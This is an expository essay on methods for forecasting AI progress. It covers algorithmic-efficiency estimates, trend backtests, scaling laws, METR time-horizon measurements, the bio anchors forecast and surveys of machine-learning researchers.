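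Reinforcement learning was decades old when it began to work on language models. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), suggests that it did so partly because the models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. A model that makes 16 attempts at a problem has a 0.16% chance of producing a correct answer to learn from if it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, and an 81% chance if it succeeds once in ten. Someone who tried the method on a weak model could have concluded that it was useless. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites findings that small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but adds that nobody has cleanly measured how the gains depend on scale.

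The next source of progress was still unclear after the first reasoning models appeared. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* listed as an open question whether further pre-training had mostly stopped yielding returns.

### Measuring the contribution of algorithms

Ho and colleagues also estimated how quickly language model algorithms had improved overall. They collected results for 231 models on standard texts and fitted a formula of this form:

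$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here *L* is the error in predicting the next word, *N* the number of weights, *D* the amount of training data and *Y* the year. The exponential terms represent better algorithms, which reduce the error each year even if the model and dataset stay the same size. On this estimate, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

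The 22,000-fold gain comes from extending that trend from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large in their data. The formula assumes that progress is smooth, so it cannot show whether a few discoveries produced most of it. It also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Ho later accepted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this second assumption might have made the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high. The estimates he collected there ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

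Gundlach and colleagues used experiments instead. In their tests of single innovations, they put back older versions of components such as the optimiser, which decides how to adjust the weights, and the method of keeping track of word order. They then trained modern transformers, "retro" transformers with four of the newer components reversed, and LSTMs at a range of sizes. For each family they fitted a curve:

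$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*C* is the computation used, and 1.9 is the estimated error that no model could remove. The exponent α was 0.093 for modern transformers, 0.089 for retro transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so ten times as much computation cuts the removable error by about 19.3%, 18.5% and 14.3% respectively. The switch from LSTMs to transformers greatly increased how fast models improve with computation, while the later refinements to transformers hardly changed it.

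This is why an innovation's value may not show at small scale. If two methods improve at different rates as scale increases, the one that is better at large scale may be worse at small scale. The fitted curves for modern transformers and LSTMs, extended to smaller scales, cross at roughly 10¹³ arithmetic operations, below which the LSTM would have looked better. A laboratory that tests every idea on one small model will discard some of the ideas that would have helped its largest models most. Testing at several sizes is safer because it also shows how quickly each method improves with scale.

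But small errors in that rate matter. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, their estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023 ranged from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, around a central estimate of 3,360-fold. Their first version had put it at 6,930-fold, according to *I don't think it helps support the idea*, a forum comment whose author thought the match with Ho's estimate was too good. The share due to two changes, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, fell only from 89% to 88% between versions, so the finding that progress was concentrated is firmer than the estimate of its total size.

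The concentration also helps explain how rare discoveries can produce a steady trend. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, and the computation used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so the advantage kept growing even without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same further improvement. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays constant when compared with ordinary transformers of the same size.

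These experiments left out improvements in training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han also used small models, and they suspect that careful data selection matters less for large ones.

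The sources of progress also differ between the best models and smaller ones. According to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), scaling accounts for more than the entire rise in scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Among smaller models, better methods let developers shrink a model greatly while keeping its performance nearly constant.

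### Computation or hardware

Sutton's explanation for such advances is that researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which helps at first, and then lose to a general method that makes better use of growing computation. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. Hooker's explanation is that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Applied to the four cases, they lead to different expectations:

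| Advance | Expectation based on Sutton | Expectation based on Hooker |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Learned features replace hand-designed ones as computers get faster | Little progress until cheap parallel chips arrive |
| Transformer | A design with fewer built-in assumptions about language wins | A design that processes words in parallel wins |
| Scaling language models | Larger models keep improving | Researchers enlarge whatever already runs well on GPUs |
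| Trained reasoning | Search and learning beat hand-written rules for reasoning | Slow progress, because writing long answers word by word uses parallel chips poorly |

Sutton's argument fits the third case best, but it would not have settled the 1995 bet, since support vector machines also learned from data. It also would not have pointed to the transformer in 2017, because LSTMs improve with computation too, though more slowly. Rodney Brooks replied within a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that people still do much of the design. For example, people designed convolution, which builds into a network the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image.

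The fourth case also fits poorly with Sutton's argument. He wanted systems that make their own discoveries, "not which contain what we have discovered", yet reinforcement learning became much more successful when applied to models already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. The gains from selecting better data also seem to show the value of human knowledge, at least in small models. But Forethought cites a study which found that, with enough computation, it is best not to filter the data at all, so these gains may not last.

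Hooker's argument explains the long wait for neural networks well, though it leaves out the lack of labelled data. It explains less well why logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from facts and rules, lost out even though Japan's Fifth Generation project built computers for it in the 1980s. Hardware alone would not have favored the transformer over convolutional networks in 2017, because both could process words in parallel.

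Gundlach's comparison partly tests the hardware explanation. It counts arithmetic operations, not training time, so the transformer gains nothing from using GPUs efficiently, yet the transformer still beats the LSTM by a growing margin. The transformer therefore seems to have had an advantage besides suiting the chips. However, researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and far less time on large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap.

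Hardware also changes in response to research. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, partly to create a market for them. Companies now design chips around transformers, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that growing computation may have influenced algorithms too, and that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were working towards large scale. If the amount of computation had been fixed, they might have found better methods for small models.

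### The missing failures

All four cases are well known because they succeeded, so they cannot show how many failed ideas looked equally promising. Imagine 1,000 research ideas, of which 20 succeed, and suppose all 20 make good use of extra computation. If 80% of the failures do too, choosing an idea with this property raises the chance of success only from 2% to 2.5%. If 10% of the failures do, the chance rises to 17%. The successes are the same in both situations, so telling the situations apart requires counting the failures that share the property.

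A second problem is hindsight. We can now say that neural networks needed thousands of times more computing power, but in 1995 the supporters of any disappointing method could have said the same about theirs. Hooker describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips the field depends on. Capsule networks may be a good idea with the wrong hardware, or they may not be good enough. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

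*Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, mentions a study of a larger set of cases, 20 years of papers from the major computer vision conference CVPR. The study found strong support for Sutton's view. This is better evidence than four famous examples, but the sample is still selected for success because it includes only papers that a leading conference accepted.

A fair sample would start with every idea proposed at some past date, or a random selection of those ideas, including ones from rejected papers and grant applications. Researchers would define success and set a deadline beforehand, then rate each idea using only documents from that time, without knowing how it turned out. They would also record how much money and computation each idea received, because an idea that nobody funded has not really failed. Some abandoned methods would need another trial on modern hardware, with as much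 tuning as the successful methods got. Even then, the results might not carry over to the late 2020s, when AI systems have become a source of advances.

The AI companies' records would be the hardest to get. Patel's sources in 2023 would not describe the ideas they were confident about, and a company has even less reason to publish a list of its failed ideas.

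## Statistical tests of trend extrapolation

A trend forecast assumes that some quantity, such as the cost of a transistor or the best score on a benchmark, will keep changing at its past rate. The forecaster does not need to predict which method will produce the next improvement. Trend forecasts are also easier to test fairly than theories drawn from famous successes, because a researcher can apply one fixed rule to many technologies at many past dates and count every forecast that went wrong.

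### Backtests on older technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested trend extrapolation in *How predictable is technological progress?* They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible starting year, they averaged the last five yearly changes in cost, projected that average forward, and compared the projection with the actual costs. This is called a backtest, meaning that each forecast uses only data from before the period it predicts. The test produced 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years.

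Their model of progress is a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *s*. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage pushes the price of memory chips 20% above its trend, a line fitted to the whole record implies that the price will soon fall back to the line, whereas a random walk applies the average yearly change to the new price. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

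The model also implies how wrong a forecast is likely to be. Over the next *t* years there will be *t* independent shocks, each with variance *s*², so together they contribute *ts*². The forecaster must also estimate the drift from the last *m* yearly changes. That estimate has variance *s*²/*m*, and a mistake in the yearly rate counts again in every year of the forecast, so it contributes *t*²*s*²/*m*. Adding the two gives

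$$\text{error variance} = s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

With six past changes, the variance of a forecast three years ahead is (3 + 9/6)*s*² = 4.5*s*², so the typical error is about 2.1*s*. Six years ahead, the variance is (6 + 36/6)*s*² = 12*s*², and the typical error is about 3.5*s*. At six years, uncertainty about the true rate contributes as much to the variance as all the future shocks. These figures assume that the forecaster knows *s*. If the forecaster has to estimate *s* from the same *m* = 6 changes, the variance is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) = 5/3, which raises the typical errors to 2.7*s* and 4.5*s*.

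For transistors, the logarithm of the cost fell by 0.50 a year on average, and *s* was 0.24. Continuing that trend for six years gives a 20-fold fall in cost. An error of 3.5*s* is a factor of 2.3, so a fall of between 9-fold and 46-fold would be unremarkable. That range is wide, but a computer maker in the 1970s could still have used it to plan for much cheaper chips.

Good and bad years also tended to cluster, which makes long forecasts worse than the simple formula implies. If half of each year's shock carries over into the next year, the typical error six years ahead rises from 3.5 to 4.4 standard deviations. Farmer and Lafond found that a version of the formula with such carry-over described the errors well across technologies and forecast lengths. They also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, so a fast trend like AI's is not necessarily steady.

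The backtest makes trend forecasting look more reliable than it would have been in practice. Farmer and Lafond chose which technologies to include by checking whether each had improved over its full record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. They dropped nuclear power, for example, because its costs rose. Their results show how reliably established trends continue, but are weaker evidence about whether a new benchmark or method will have a trend at all.

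Using a second trend may not help much. Wright's law predicts that costs fall with the total amount produced, rather than just with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two kinds of trend and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging the forecasts would remove little of the error. Farmer and Lafond recommend using trend forecasts alongside expert opinion, and forecasting tournaments can compare the accuracy of the two.

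Farmer and Lafond had trouble finding units that keep the same meaning over time. Dollars per kilowatt-hour is a good unit, but the price of a television is a poor measure of progress because televisions themselves have improved so much. Dropping every doubtful case would have left them with little data. The problem is worse for AI because capability has no natural unit, which is much of the reason it is hard to extrapolate.

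### Scaling laws and sudden abilities

The steadiest trends in machine learning are scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's error in predicting text to the computation, data or number of weights that went into it. The curve that Kaplan's team published in 2020 is an example. A laboratory can train a series of small models, fit the formula to their errors, and predict the error of a much larger model before training it. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company accurately predicted that model's final error from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

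A scaling law forecasts a model's performance at a given amount of computation, but not when that performance will be reached. Forecasting the date requires separate forecasts of spending and chip prices. A scaling law also does not show which tasks the model will be able to do.

Steady improvement in prediction can produce a sudden rise in a task score. Suppose a task's answer has ten digits, all of which must be right, and errors on different digits are independent. As a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and then 98%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and then 82%. Someone who scored only whole answers would see almost no progress for a long time, then a rapid improvement.

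In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored near zero, or no better than guessing, while larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced most of the apparent jumps. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, performance improved smoothly with scale. When they used larger test sets, they found that small models had low but non-zero accuracy.

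Later work supported parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with the same error in predicting text tended to do about equally well on a task, whatever their size. They also found that on some tasks performance stayed near chance until that error fell below a threshold, even under a metric that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024 that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the specific wrong answers listed. A model can assign more probability to the right answer than before and still choose a wrong one because it assigns that one even more.

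The dispute matters less to a forecaster than it seems to. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the jump is real for anyone who relies on the answer. A forecaster can use the smoother measure to anticipate the jump only if someone has chosen that measure beforehand, recorded it for weaker models, and worked out what value the task requires.

### Straight lines through percentage scores

Even a score that rises steadily needs care, because a percentage has a floor and a ceiling. Forecasters often convert it to a logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success:

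$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, a score of 5% has a logit of −2.94, and a score of 95% has a logit of +2.94. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so a constant rate of improvement in logits never produces a score above 100%.

On an invented benchmark, the best model's score starts at 5%, a logit of −2.94, and rises by 0.45 logits a month. After four months the logit is −2.94 + 1.8 = −1.14, which is a score of 24%. The table continues the calculation and compares it with a straight line drawn through the first four months of percentages.

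| Month | Score | Straight line through months 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 24% | 24% |
| 8 | 66% | 43% |
| 12 | 92% | 62% |

The straight line makes a benchmark that AI has nearly solved look far from solved. Even if the rate of improvement stayed the same, someone who waited and drew the line through months 4 and 8 would make the opposite mistake and predict 107% at month 12.

Early trends are very uncertain on the logit scale. A model that gets five of 100 questions right might have a true success rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and in logits that range equals nearly four months of progress at the assumed rate. Forecasters also have to allow for guessing, which sets a floor of 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test. Errors in the answer key can put the ceiling well below 100%.

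Nobody knows whether equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down need a scale with equal units, such as degrees Celsius, and that no measure of AI capability has them. A gain from 5% to 24% may take much less or much more research than a gain from 66% to 92%, depending on which questions remain.

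### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task, normally six times. METR fits a curve of the form

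$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta\,(\log h - \log d)$$

where *P* is the chance of success, *d* is how long the task takes a person, and *h* is the time horizon. When *d* equals *h* the logit is 0, so the chance of success is 50%.

The horizon describes how difficult a task the system can manage, and the system's own working time is usually several times shorter. Success rates also vary among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

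Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon measure in March 2025 and estimated the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Small differences in the doubling time lead to large differences in the forecast over time. Starting from a rounded one hour in March 2025, the horizon after 20 months would be about 7 hours if it doubles every seven months, 32 hours if it doubles every four, and 47 hours if it doubles every 3.6.

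Twenty months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The seven-month trend was much too slow. The new figures do not exactly fit the old starting point of 1 hour, however. Going from 1 hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes a doubling every 4.2 months. With a doubling every 3.6 months, the best model of March 2025 would have had to start at about 34 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues used a new set of harder tasks, which could easily explain a gap of this size.

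An earlier change of tasks measurably affected the estimated trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The table gives the doubling times for different starting dates, and what each implies if it continues for a year from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model that had the longest horizon at that point.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Implied horizon, November 2026 | Doubling time, revised tasks | Implied horizon, November 2026 |
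|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 197 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours | 131 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 49 hours | 89 days | 93 hours |

A forecaster could defend any of these windows. A longer window includes more data, which reduces the *t*²/*m* part of the error if the underlying rate has not changed, while a shorter one follows the current rate more closely but relies on a few models. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra started from the long trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains why her forecasts looked too low within about a month. In November, METR measured 27 hours, which is between the long-window and short-window forecasts. The middle window did best, but this is weak evidence because it is only one outcome, on a new set of tasks.

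*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's figures for November 2026 show no sign of this yet, since their doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

The January revision made the trend steeper partly by rescoring existing models. On the revised tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thought would take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the revised tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over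 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

Reanalyses suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plausible systematic error in those times, however, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could become anything from about 4 to 23 hours. Such an error would change every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The doubling time would change if METR had recruited better people for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

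Time horizons grew at a similar pace on a different set of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used machine learning problems and had a language model estimate how long each would take a person. The horizons doubled every 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 months. But GPT-5's horizon was about four times as long on these problems (14.5 hours) as on METR's revised tasks (3.6 hours).

Equal multiples of human time may still not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller increase in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although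 both are tenfold increases in time.

This could explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour the following February, so much of the rise took place in a range where longer tasks are barely harder. The same effect can't explain the growth over the next nine months, because longer tasks are harder in that range. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 5.3 hours, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

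A horizon measured on tidy tasks also overstates what AI can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score the results, and METR likens its human completion times to those of a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ too much for this gap to show that METR's measurements are wrong, but it does mean that METR's graph is not a reliable guide to when AI will do a month of real research.

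### When the process behind the trend changes

The error formula assumes a constant average rate of progress. If the rate changes, errors grow much faster than the formula predicts. Suppose a technology improves by an average of 4*s* a year, where *s* is the typical size of its yearly shocks, and its rate of improvement doubles just after someone makes a forecast. Three years later the forecast is off by three years of improvement at the old rate, or 12*s*, while the formula gives a typical error of 2.1*s*.

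Farmer and Lafond's records include several breaks in trend, but these were not large or common enough to make trend forecasts useless. AI has since had at least one such break. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier models, though the exact rate is uncertain. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results for reinforcement learning. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

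A second break may come from AI doing AI research, since the rate of progress would then depend on the level already reached. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's contribution to the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The main published evidence is an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

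A few points on a graph can fit more than one trend. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when its Mythos model arrived, with the same rate before and after. The unreleased models that METR included make that explanation hard to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. The difference affects forecasts because a steeper slope adds more every year, whereas a jump raises the level only once.

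Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot reproduce the conclusion as a statistical result, so they have to rely partly on the judgement of well-informed people. The conclusion still influenced forecasters, and the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier that month largely because of it.

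If the estimate is right, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasoning. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Researchers also need computation for experiments, and if labour and computation matter equally, then

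$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computation}}$$

If the rate of progress grows with the square root of labour, then with computation fixed, doubling the rate takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra raises the 9 to about 10, because a faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, because the calculation depends heavily on the square-root assumption and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

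A controlled experiment would be better evidence. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in 8, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the gain over an older model on one task, so it doesn't test the tenfold estimate. But repeating the experiment with each new model could show whether the gains are growing.

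### One wrong number in the bio anchors forecast

Long-range forecasts often multiply several trends together, and an error in one can dominate the result. Cotra's 2020 "bio anchors" forecast, for example, estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by comparing the computation needed to train it with the computation developers could afford.

For the first part of the comparison, *Biological Anchors* used biology as a guide. One estimate converted the computing power of the human brain into a neural network with about 10¹⁵ weights. Training that network would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, multiplied by a factor for how long the system has to wait to learn whether an action worked. Other anchors gave very different estimates, including 10⁴⁵ operations for all the brains in the history of evolution. Cotra took a weighted average of the estimates. By comparison,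 training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations.

The second part projected the growth of "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the assumptions with later measurements. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for the following years was 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, Cotra projected that effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

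The 30% came mostly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much less computation it took over time to match AlexNet's 2012 performance. They found that efficiency improved by about 70% a year. Cotra lowered the figure because she thought that progress on a narrow benchmark probably exaggerated progress on harder problems. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard ones. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

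A simplified calculation shows how the assumed rate of algorithmic progress affects a forecast. If AGI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3, growth of 3.6-fold a year takes nearly 22 years to reach that level. Raising only the rate of algorithmic progress, from 30% to 200% a year, increases the growth to 8.3-fold a year and shortens the wait to 13 years. The effect is larger if spending stops growing, because algorithmic progress then accounts for more of the growth. With chips improving by 30% a year and spending flat, the last million-fold increase takes 26 years at the lower algorithmic rate and 10 at the higher one.

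Cotra's central estimate was in the 2050s. Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model, which added a speed-up from AI helping with research, gave 2043. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's figures, it gave 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought the original forecast very close to the dates people in the field now give. However, the corrected rate is uncertain, since published estimates of it differ enormously.

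The model's stated uncertainty was also too small. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones that now look most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher who reviewed it two years later, pointed out that it used single values for rates such as algorithmic progress, when it should have used a range that could change over time. A range would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended on a number from one paper.

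### Right about the pace, wrong about the source

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of bio anchors, expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would discover a new paradigm before the existing one led to AGI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that he was right to expect an earlier date, but no new paradigm has replaced deep learning so far. Instead, deep learning improved faster than Cotra had assumed.

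Extrapolating the growth in time horizons from 2024 would have predicted roughly the right pace through 2026, but not whether the gains would come from reinforcement learning, better data or a new architecture. A laboratory has to choose which of the three to fund.

The trend on checkable tasks may not extend to work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is slow to appear and hard to define. We cannot tell from a graph of progress on checkable tasks whether anyone will find a training method that works for the others.

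## Surveys of machine learning researchers

Researchers know things that a graph of past scores doesn't show, such as which methods are working in unpublished experiments. Surveys are an attempt to gather this knowledge by asking hundreds or thousands of researchers for dates and probabilities. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

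### Respondents and questions

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, and 352 (21%) responded. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues and contacted about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (about 15%) responded. The December 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

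When 85% of the people invited don't reply, the results may depend on who does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes several precautions against this kind of bias. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", many respondents received $50, and the organisers looked up the backgrounds of people who did not reply. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected human-level AI earlier, so if everyone had replied, the forecast date would probably have been somewhat earlier. Nobody can check whether non-respondents would have given different forecasts from respondents with the same backgrounds.

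In the most widely reported question, respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group instead estimates when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt. Other questions cover individual milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The 2023 survey had 39 of these, with about 250 answers each.

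Half of the respondents get three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimate how many years it will take before AI has each chance of having reached the milestone. The other half get three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and estimate the chance that AI will reach the milestone within each period.

### Turning the answers into one date

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a curve to each respondent's three answers, giving that person's probability for every future year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable parameters, and then averaged the *n* curves:

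$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is respondent *i*'s probability that AI will reach the milestone by year *t*. The headline date is the year in which the average, $F(t)$, reaches 50%.

That date can be fragile when opinion is divided. Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are certain that a milestone will take 20 years, and the other 49 are certain it will take 200. The average probability reaches 50% after 20 years. If two of the 51 switch to the other group, it reaches 50% after 200 years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found roughly this kind of division on the occupations question. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%.

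Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see which choices affect the result, and found that the choice of curve hardly matters. A gamma curve usually cannot pass through all three of a person's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves that fit all three answers exactly still produced nearly the same overall forecast.

The method of averaging matters much more. If five people give probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% for some year, the mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. Averaging years instead of probabilities is even worse, because a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents to the tasks question who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310.

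| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks question, mean probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations question, mean probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski prefers the summary in the bottom row, although he has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. (The middle occupations date is 2116 in the original paper.) A reader could fairly cite 2047, 2073 or 2116 from the same survey, depending on the analysis.

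A single date also doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far they differed from the typical AI researcher on the date for the tasks question, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". With so many respondents, the confidence interval around the average curve can be narrow even when they disagree widely, because it measures only how precisely the average is known.

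### Changes in wording

Part of the apparent disagreement comes from the questions. In 2023, respondents who chose a year for each probability put the 50% date for the tasks question 17 years away, while those who chose a probability for each year put it 34 years away. Both forms measure the same belief, and AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the difference must come from the wording.

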